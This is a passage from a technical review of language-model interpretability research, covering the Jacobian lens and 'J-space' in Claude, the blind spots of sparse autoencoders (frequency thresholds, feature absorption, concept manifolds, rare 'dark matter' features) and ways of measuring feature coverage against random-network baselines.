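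They also defend the analysis of representations. The easy feature did drive half of the network's answers, and the two-task network resembled the easy-task network because the two shared a computation. But the imbalance could leave an account of the network incomplete. Like Sharkey and colleagues, they warn of a streetlight effect, which they say gets worse if the easiest signals to detect are also the simplest to interpret.

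Changing the measure does not solve this. Cosine similarity, which depends less obviously on variance, gave similarly biased results. Ignoring variance would introduce a different bias, because much of a layer's activity is noise. The two-question network has only two outputs, so only two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect its answers, however much the others vary.

Experiments that alter a representation and observe the result are stronger evidence of its role, but researchers usually choose what to alter with the same variance-based tools. A strong intervention on one signal can also mask the effects of others and make that signal look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of behaviour and checking which parts the known representations fail to explain.

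### Searching by effect instead of variance

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for representations by their effect on a model's words, and measured their variance afterwards. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary:

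1. For an activation in the chosen layer, it calculates how a tiny change to each number would alter the activations near the end of the network, at the same position in the text and at every later one. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
2. It averages the tables over many positions and a thousand short texts. The average keeps an activation's general tendency to bring up a word and removes effects specific to one context.
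3. It multiplies the result by the weights that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token.

If an activation points strongly along the direction for "spider", the model is more likely to produce that token at some point, though not necessarily next. In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

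The vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so mixing enough of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limited each mixture to a small number of directions, usually at most 25, and called the activations such mixtures can produce the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active above chance, and they explained at most 10% more of the variance than a set of random directions did. This figure depends on these choices, and a higher limit would raise it.

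### A small part with a large effect

To compare the J-space with the rest of an activation, the researchers split the representations of particular concepts into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped one concept for another using only one of the parts. In the first experiment, the model thought of an item from a category, such as sports, and named it. A swap succeeded if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers. In the second, the model answered questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about the spider, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer became the most likely one.

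| Experiment | Variance in the J-space part | Success with the J-space part | Success with the remainder | Remainder, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | about 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

For the first row, the researchers scaled both parts to the same length before the exchange. At 6–7% of the variance, the J-space part would naturally be only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The comparison therefore shows that the J-space part has more effect for its size, but not how much each part contributes at its normal strength. The last column is more informative because it shows that holding the J-space fixed removed most or all of the remainder's effect. This suggests that the remainder influenced these answers mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

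A small signal can have a large effect if later layers amplify it, as in the invented example with weights of 1 and 3. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions.

### What Claude lost and kept

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space during whole tasks. At every position in the text, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens directions, across a range of layers. They exempted directions for tokens the model was already likely to produce next, so that the test would affect the model's internal steps more than its choice of words.

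At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores for analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets dropped well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, unmodified model. But the model was about as good as before at judging whether a review was positive, finding an answer in a passage, recognising ungrammatical sentences and answering multiple-choice exam questions. It did better on mathematical word problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to keep track of internally.

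Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space. The full results are more mixed. Scores hardly fell on multiple-choice questions but fell sharply on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions without answer options.

A more targeted experiment showed that the remainder affects the model's output. The researchers gave the model passages in various languages and swapped the language's name in the J-space, for example replacing "Spanish" with "French". After that swap, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have represented the language somewhere outside the part they had changed.

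The same was true of line lengths. The model broke lines of text at about the right column although no number appeared in the J-space, and changing the numbers there did not affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, the number appeared in the J-space and the answer followed it.

A legible part of a network can therefore matter a great deal even if it holds less than a tenth of the variance. But a researcher who studied only the J-space would miss much of how the model writes grammatical text, stays in one language and lays out a page. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could also bypass the J-space if training had made it routine.

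Some of the remainder is legible too. After excluding latents that simply trigger the next word, the researchers found that at most about 15% of the latents in their sparse autoencoders lined up with the J-space. Many of the others had plain descriptions, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

### Objections from outside Anthropic

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the "global workspace", from the theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects comments that Anthropic invited. Most concern this comparison, but several also bear on how much the small J-space does.

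Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, point out that the Jacobian lens looks for directions that influence the model's output, so the directions it finds are likely to be unusually influential. They think this selection effect could explain why so much of the network responds to those directions. They still consider the central result far from trivial, because the method didn't guarantee that the same directions would be used for reports, planning and arithmetic.

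They also object that the lens depends on the model's vocabulary. It has no direction for a concept without its own token, which may include "sheepdog", but it has separate directions for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG". If the model has a set of widely shared representations, the J-space will match it only roughly, and the true set could hold more of the variance. By contrast, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, argue that the lens overcounts concepts, because many of the 25 active directions are facets of the same idea and the real number of separate ideas is much smaller.

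Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that models store intermediate results in a shared format, but is less sure of the details. He expects the lens to miss some important content and to produce many false positives. He and two collaborators repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. Tests on translation and misspelt words gave results similar to Claude's, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

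The two-step questions are the most worrying case, because they supply much of the evidence that the J-space carries reasoning. In Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suggests that the directions for related words, such as "France" and "Paris", may overlap, so swapping "France" could change the capital directly. This explanation fits Claude less well, because swapping the middle step there took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model computed the middle step first.

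### Which latents affect the output?

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe an early attempt to find a better guide than variance to what a signal does. They studied the latents of a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts MLP outputs in several layers instead of one.

When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two latents for "green" became active. Both responded to similar texts and promoted similar words. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent mostly fed into later latents for the numerical codes that web designers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

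To see whether such connections are useful more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, suppressing only one of them changed the model's answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the latents by how likely they were to be the one that mattered. The score is

(rank of the correct latent − 1) / (number of latents − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

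| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts, plus the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Those texts, plus the later latents it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Researchers usually label a latent from the texts that activate it most, but here using those texts was barely better than guessing. Connections to later latents helped more, but even the best score was far from 0. These results are preliminary because they cover only ten groups. The researchers also deliberately chose latents that were hard to tell apart, so typical latents may be easier.

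The experiment shows that a latent can be active without affecting the answer, but it did not test whether the more strongly active latents in each group were more likely to matter. Gurnee and colleagues found that latents aligned with the J-space were more strongly active than average when they were active, but were active less often in the later middle layers. Variance can miss strong but infrequent signals. A latent active at strength 2 on 1% of tokens has a mean squared activation of 0.04, while one active at strength 1 on 10% of tokens has 0.1.

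### Which way FVU can mislead

Rough FVU values for imaginary dictionaries follow from the shares of variance in the two sets of experiments.

| What the dictionary rebuilds | FVU | Likely result of using the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, everything except the hard feature | about 0.05 | One of the two answers becomes a guess |
| Small network, only the easy and hard features | up to about 0.45 | Both answers could still be right |
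| Claude, everything except the J-space | up to about 0.10 | Fluent text, but failure on most two-step questions |
| Claude, only the J-space | about 0.90 or more | Untested, but much routine processing would lack its usual input |

FVU makes the dictionary look better than it is in the first and third rows, because the missing signal is small but the network needs it. It makes the dictionary look worse than it is in the second row, where most of the missing variance has no effect on the answers. In the fourth, the high FVU might lead a reader to dismiss a dictionary that had captured the main ingredients of multi-step reasoning, though it would correctly indicate that much else was missing. For a single answer, FVU can also make a dictionary look too good because it includes the variance explained by latents like the second "green" one, which are active but play no part in the answer.

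Many developers measure the model's loss after substituting the dictionary's reconstruction, but this only partly solves the problem. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model's predictions changed much less at most positions in ordinary text than they did on two-step questions. A dictionary that omitted the J-space could therefore still score well on average over ordinary text, much as an image network's overall accuracy barely reflected the damage from removing its bed unit. To detect the omission, developers would also have to test the reconstruction on tasks that depend on unstated intermediate steps.

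## Which concepts do sparse autoencoders fail to find?

Reconstruction error measures how much activity a dictionary leaves out, but it doesn't identify the missing concepts. To find those, a researcher has to start from a list of concepts and look for a latent for each one. Templeton and colleagues did this with the three dictionaries they had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Searching for London boroughs

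They tested families of related concepts, such as London boroughs and chemical elements. Each concept went through three steps:

1. The researchers gave the model a prompt that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active latents, and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each one responds to.
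3. A human rater read the explanations and decided whether any of them singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

The result of the third step can depend on a single word. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but one that said "especially" Feynman would just pass. A real Feynman latent could also fail the test because it was only the sixth most active, or because Sonnet described it too vaguely.

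Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which leaves roughly 13 with no latent that passed the test.

### The frequency threshold

Sparse autoencoders were much more likely to have latents for concepts that appeared often in text. Templeton and colleagues took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted their names in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. They chose names with few other meanings, though a text search for the metal "lead" still counts uses of the verb. Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

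In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of live latents)

Live latents are all those that are not dead. The rule gives these approximate thresholds:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents | Mentions needed per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
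| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 83 |

By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest one had. The training text would probably have to grow too, and by the same factor if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept. Training compute depends on the number of latents multiplied by the amount of text, so it would then rise by a factor of 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000.

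Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary learned concepts strictly in order of frequency, doubling its size would, under this law, halve the frequency of its rarest concept.

A dictionary might miss a rare concept because the autoencoder was trained on too few examples of it, or because Claude was trained on too few to represent it distinctly. The cause is uncertain because the autoencoders' training text closely resembled Claude's. Autoencoders trained on images can also miss rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on bird photographs learned no dedicated latent for purple underparts, and attributes this to how few of the birds had them.

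A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own, because several latents can represent it together. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The bird study also found that groups of latents matched visual attributes better than single latents did. The dictionary may therefore preserve information about more than the 60% of boroughs that have their own latents.

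### Concepts that take up many latents

The threshold rule works best for concepts that need one latent each. Other concepts, such as years, temperatures and colours, take a continuous range of values. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents such values along curves and surfaces, known as manifolds. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

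An autoencoder can reconstruct any point on a circle from four latents, one for each direction along two axes, but most points then need two active latents. It can instead divide the circle into arcs and give each arc a latent, so that only one has to be active at a time. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, the latents are evenly spaced, and only the nearest one is active:

| Latents on the circle | Average squared error |
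|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 0.0057 |
| 48 | 0.0014 |

Each extra latent for the circular feature lowers the error a little, but that latent could have represented a rare concept instead. Suppose the circular feature is present on 10% of tokens, and a rare concept is present at strength 1 on one token in a million. Leaving aside the penalty for active latents, a latent for the rare concept would lower the average error by 0.000001. Going from 24 to 48 latents for the circular feature would lower the average error by about 0.000018 per latent, or 18 times as much. Training would favour the circular feature until it had about 90 latents.

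A circle fills up quickly, but a surface with more dimensions may not. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analysed the competition with two quantities:

- α describes how quickly features become rarer. The ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α).
- β describes how quickly extra latents stop helping. The loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β.

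If β is larger than α, the number of features a dictionary finds grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller, adding latents to common manifolds nearly always helps more than using them to find new features, so the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. Michaud and colleagues simulated the best allocation of latents for a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α. A dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to that manifold.

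Nobody has measured α or β for a real network's features, so the researchers don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. Their experiments give a reason to doubt that they do. Autoencoders trained on points at a fixed distance from the centre of a high-dimensional sphere could use at least 10,000 latents. When the researchers let the distance vary, as the strength of a feature seems to do in real networks, the autoencoders stopped improving after about two latents per dimension.

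To look for the problem in Llama, Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained share levelled off only after they had added many more latents than the manifold has dimensions. Real dictionaries therefore spread continuous concepts over more latents than necessary, but the experiment did not measure whether rarer concepts were represented less well as a result.

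Spreading a continuous concept across many latents also makes it harder to recognise. In most of the dictionaries, some latents responded to the last digit of a year, becoming active once every ten years, and others to the decade. A researcher looking for a single "year" latent would find only fragments. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some whole concepts, including temperature, colour and political bias, by grouping latents that tended to be active together or to exclude each other. The grouping also revealed a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which tracked how imprecise a scientific measurement was. They warn that such grouping is unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

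### When a specific latent silences a general one

A dictionary's latent for a concept can also fail to activate on some of the concept's clearest examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It arises when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

Suppose the network represents the token "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An autoencoder could reconstruct it in two ways:

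| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "short" latent | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |
| Latents active on "short" | both | only the "short" latent |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty, counting active latents | 2λ | λ |
| Penalty, adding up their values | 2λ | about 1.41λ |

(The last row assumes that every latent's direction has length 1.) Absorption gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty, so training favours a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short".

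Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption with four artificial features. An autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present. They proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation.

They then found it in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in layer 3 responded to most tokens starting with S, but not to "short", even though the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" was active instead. It pointed only about a fifth as strongly along the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Removing this latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers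 had taken out the part of it that pointed along "starts with S".

"A is for Absorption" measured absorption more widely by training linear probes to detect each word's first letter, then finding words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for that letter. Such a word counted as a case of absorption only if one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and affected the model's spelling much more than any other latent did. Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is weakly active.

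*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, describes a latent that might respond to 95% of words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. These gaps are hard to notice from the latent's strongest activations, which will all be on words starting with S. A test of recall would reveal the missed words.

A larger dictionary can represent general concepts less well even as it adds rare ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries of different sizes for a small model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the dictionary with 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A general concept can also disappear, for example if latents for full stops,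 commas and question marks replace a single latent for punctuation. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which only a third of the latents in a dictionary of twice the size represented new concepts, while the rest covered concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary.

Their remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains nested groups of latents. The first group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The smallest group has no room for a "Lily" latent, so its latent for female words has to cover Lily too. This greatly reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B but made reconstruction slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nothing guarantees the same useful features will reappear when developers retrain the autoencoder.

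The penalty can also favour the general concept at the expense of specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although it works in the opposite direction. In their model, "apple" and "pear" share a "fruit" direction of length 1, and each adds a perpendicular part of length α. If k fruits are present at once, separate latents reconstruct the activation perfectly for a penalty of kλ. A single "fruit" latent costs only λ but leaves a squared error of kα². The single latent is therefore cheaper when

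λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the "fruit" latent has a lower loss than the specific latents if λ exceeds 0.5 when two fruits are present, or 0.33 when four are. When only one fruit is present, the "fruit" latent never has a lower loss, because it adds error without reducing the penalty. The formula compares using only the general latent with using only specific ones, but a real dictionary can mix them. In 12 of 16 settings, autoencoders trained on artificial data switched between the two close to the predicted point. In the other four, they kept a general latent alongside specific ones.

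### Features that are not directions

Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that every feature is a direction. Absorption can occur even if this is true, but some features may not be directions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studied small networks trained on artificial tasks. According to Engels and colleagues, the features it found are "onion-like" and do not lie in a linear subspace.

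An invented example shows why such features are a problem. Suppose a network stores two digits as a single number along one direction, so that 4 and 7 become 47. The second digit is 7 at 7, 17, 27 and so on up to 97, but not in between. A latent along this direction becomes more active as the whole number rises, so it tracks mainly the first digit. No direction in the activation tracks the second digit alone, although a later part of the network could recover it with a nonlinear calculation.

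In a set of research notes from Anthropic, Chris Olah separates two ideas that researchers often combine under the name "linear representation". The first is that every feature has a single dimension, and the second is that features add together and scale up as they become more intense. Curved features conflict only with the first idea. For example, the days of the week could form a loop and still add and scale, and most existing methods would then need little change. If features did not add and scale, researchers would have to rethink much more, including how to interpret a network's weights.

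It is unclear how much large language models rely on such features. The onion-like ones were found in small synthetic networks, and sparse autoencoders can't be used to estimate that reliance because they detect only directions. Such features could account for some of the nonlinear reconstruction error that Engels and colleagues measured, but that error could also have other sources.

### Will rare features stay out of reach?

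In the same notes, published in July 2024, Olah conjectured that most of a network's features may be too rare for dictionaries to find. He called these features "dark matter", a term other researchers use for reconstruction error. He compared dictionary learning to telescopes, which reveal fainter stars as they improve but might still leave much of the universe invisible.

Olah estimated the total number of features using Claude's knowledge of San Francisco. The largest Claude dictionary, which he credited with 13 million features, had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods. Claude also knew about small coffee shops and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah assumed there were at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggested a total of at least 1.3 billion features. By the threshold rule, finding them would take a dictionary with over a billion live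 latents. He added that these features might matter less individually because they are uncommon, and he left open whether a much more efficient method could find them.

The estimate treats each place Claude knows about as a separate feature. Claude might instead represent a coffee shop by combining more common features, such as those for its neighbourhood, its type of business and the words in its name. Claude could then have far fewer features than things it knows about.

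Dictionaries trained on narrow domains offer a partial test of the conjecture, because a concept that is rare in general text may be common in specialised text. Suppose a disease appears once in 50 million tokens of general text but is 1,000 times as common in medical text. Under the threshold rule, a general dictionary would need about 50 million live latents to include the disease, while a medical one would need only about 50,000.

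The results of O'Neill and colleagues fit this prediction. Their dictionaries trained on medical text explained more variance in medical text than general dictionaries of the same size. The medical latents they show include ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and a test that distinguishes types of bacteria. Those they show from a general dictionary, run on the same text, include ones for "often", "get" and the articles "a" and "an". These examples were selected, not randomly sampled. But the researchers changed the autoencoder's training text and not the language model, so the gain in explained variance must come from structure that the model already had and the general dictionaries missed. At least in this case, the limit was partly in the autoencoder. They also cite a study in which dictionaries trained on general text had no latents for a chat model's refusals, while dictionaries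 trained on chat data did.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested rare concepts more directly. They started with about 9,200 tokens of physics papers and searched a large collection of web text for similar passages, finding 13.9 million tokens. They continued training a general Gemma 2B dictionary of 16,384 latents on these passages and, for comparison, a second copy on the whole web collection. They counted a word from physics papers as covered if it was among the ten words that some latent promoted most strongly. The specialised dictionary covered significantly more of the rare words, many of them physics terms. This measure is crude because a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

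They also changed how training combines the errors on different passages. The usual loss is an average, so a few badly reconstructed passages make little difference. They replaced it with

(1/t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss))

For four passages with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. The new formula gives 3.67 at t = 1 and approaches 5, the worst loss, as t grows. Dictionaries trained with a large t covered more rare words. In a small model trained on children's stories, a large t also reduced the error on rare words, while the average error rose slightly.

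Muhamed and colleagues studied a classifier that relied partly on gender to tell professors from nurses, because it was trained only on male professors and female nurses. They removed the latents that contributed most to this reliance. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with a general dictionary and to 88.5% with a specialised one. When they then retrained the classifier, the gap between the dictionaries almost disappeared (89.0% with the general one and 89.5% with the specialised one), so the general dictionary's omissions mattered less than the first comparison suggests.

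These studies weaken the pessimistic part of Olah's conjecture, because they found concepts that general dictionaries of the same size had missed. But they did not test anything as rare as a single coffee shop, and narrow training does not reduce the total number of latents needed. If there are 1.3 billion features, covering them would take about 20,000 dictionaries of 65,536 latents each, even with no overlap and no dead latents.

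Researchers also have to choose the domains for specialised dictionaries. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the initial examples, and that unrepresentative ones could produce a biased dictionary. A general dictionary is more likely to include concepts that are common in its training text, while a specialised one is more likely to include concepts from a field that a researcher already considered worth studying. Both would still miss rare concepts in fields that nobody has chosen.

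## How is feature coverage measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Feature coverage is the fraction of features or concepts on a list that a dictionary captures. When Templeton and colleagues found latents for about 60% of London boroughs, the list was easy to draw up. Nobody has a list of everything a language model represents, so researchers instead use the facts of a board game, published catalogues of human concepts, or artificial features they planted themselves. They also need a rule for what counts as captured, which can affect the result as much as the list does.

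### Chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two small language models trained only on game transcripts, one for chess and one for Othello. The transcripts list the moves but don't show the board. Linear probes can still read the position from the models' activations, so the models must compute it. The position breaks down naturally into a list of facts. Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which gives 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has two kinds of disc and the same number of squares, for a total of 128.

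To calculate coverage, Karvonen and colleagues first turned each latent into a yes-or-no detector, which counts as on when the latent exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum activation. They then scored each detector on each fact with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

coverage = average over all facts of (the highest F1 that any latent reaches on that fact)

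A coverage of 0.5 could mean that the dictionary has perfect latents for half the facts and none for the rest, or that it has a mediocre latent for every fact, so coverage doesn't exactly measure the share of facts found.

Their other measure, board reconstruction, combines latents. They used 1,000 games to find every latent with a precision of at least 95% for some fact. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever any of its latents was on, and calculated the F1 of the predicted boards. The table gives their best scores.

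| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Dictionary for a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction can be much higher than coverage because several narrow latents may each detect the same fact in different positions. Suppose five latents each detect the knight on f3 in a different fifth of the positions where it stands there, and never respond otherwise. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so the best F1 for any single latent is 0.33, even though the five together detect the knight every time.

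The probes had the advantage of labelled examples, but their scores show that the activations contained nearly all the information. The shortfall therefore came from the dictionaries, not the models.

The scores for random weights show that the floor is above zero. If a fact is true in a share p of positions, a latent that is always on has a precision of p and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). A chess board holds at most 32 pieces, so no more than about 4% of the 768 facts are true at once. In Othello the share rises to half as the board fills up. This probably helps to explain why the random model scored higher in Othello. One simple correction is to measure how far the dictionary gets from the random score to the probe score:

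(0.48 − 0.11) / (0.98 − 0.11) = 0.43 for chess

(0.52 − 0.27) / (0.99 − 0.27) = 0.35 for Othello

The raw figures put Othello slightly ahead, and the corrected ones put chess ahead.

Dictionaries with 8,192 latents scored no better than those with 4,096 on the usual measures, sparsity and loss recovered, but they covered more of the board.

Many of the latents responded to surface properties of the transcript that were not on the list, such as particular tokens. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues added a list of strategic facts, such as whether a piece is pinned, which they chose using their own knowledge of the game and earlier research on a chess program. They acknowledge that such lists depend on researchers' preconceptions. If the model tracked a pattern that no chess player had named, a dictionary could miss it without getting a lower score.

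### Catalogues of human concepts

Outside games, researchers can use a list that experts have already made. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) does this for AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite images as 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land. The paper compares latents with published maps of land cover, roads, soils and landforms, using the 159 classes that were common enough to test.

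They scored a latent on a class with the AUROC. This is the probability that the latent is more active on a random pixel from the class than on a random pixel outside it, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5. If a latent scored below that, they subtracted the score from 1, so that a latent could also mark a class by staying silent on it. Coverage is then a count:

coverage at threshold τ = number of classes on which at least one latent scores τ or more

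They compared dictionaries of 1,024 latents, about 16 active per pixel, against the original 64 numbers and two kinds of random dictionary.

| Representation | Classes covered at 0.60 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 64 numbers | 151 | 147 |
| Trained dictionary, Matryoshka | 146 | 126 |
| Trained dictionary, BatchTopK | 140 | 116 |
| Trained dictionary, ReLU | 111 | 87 |
| Random directions with a trained encoder | 129 | 110 |
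| Random directions, nothing trained | 120 | 88 |

The trained BatchTopK dictionary covered 140 of 159 classes (88%), which is less impressive given that an untrained dictionary covered 75%. At the stricter threshold the figures were 73% and 55%, so the gap grew from 20 classes to 28. The trained ReLU dictionary covered fewer classes than the untrained one at both thresholds. Each row comes from a single training run, so how much the counts would vary between runs is unknown.

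The random dictionary did well partly because the 64 numbers already contained the information and partly because the rule keeps the best of 1,024 latents. If each random direction had a 1 in 1,000 chance of lining up well enough with a given class, at least one of 1,024 independent directions would do so 64% of the time. A larger dictionary has more chances to match a class, so its coverage can rise even if it has learned nothing more.

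The rule also favours latents that are active on many pixels. A latent active on a quarter of a class's pixels and nowhere else would detect part of the class with perfect precision, but its AUROC would be only 0.625, which is enough to count at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. This helps explain why the original 64 numbers, which are almost never zero, beat every sparse dictionary at the higher threshold.

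Training made a much clearer difference to reconstruction than to the count of classes. The BatchTopK dictionary left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for random directions with a trained encoder. The count of classes reflected only a little of what the trained dictionary had learned about the data.

The catalogue also doesn't account for most of the latents. Benson and colleagues grouped similar classes into 20 broad concepts and found that 80% of the live latents in the Matryoshka dictionary matched none of them. Such a latent might represent something real that no one has mapped, or it might not represent anything a person would name.

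### Random networks and a dead salmon

Scoring a random dictionary on a trained network gives a null baseline for the dictionary, which is the score possible without learning any directions. To get a null baseline for the network, researchers can train a dictionary on a random network, such as the untrained copy of Pythia-70M.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the second kind. They found plausible latents in language models with random weights, and in several settings these latents scored about as well on automated tests as latents from trained models. This is probably because a random network still receives real text, and different words produce different activations. A latent can therefore respond to one word even though the network has learned nothing about it.

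The board-game models fit this explanation. Reconstruction was very poor when their weights were random, presumably because the transcript does not state the position of the pieces and a network has to calculate it. A list of concepts is therefore a better test if an untrained network cannot easily get them from the input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results with a well-known neuroscience demonstration. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signal was significantly related to the photographs. With a 5% threshold, 10,000 tests of pure noise produce about 500 significant results.

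Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests might not remove such a result, because a random network can preserve real information about which words a sentence contains. Comparing the trained network with random ones would at least show how much of the result depends on training.

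They recommend doing this as a formal test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to copies with random weights, and asks how often the copies do as well. A common way to calculate the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

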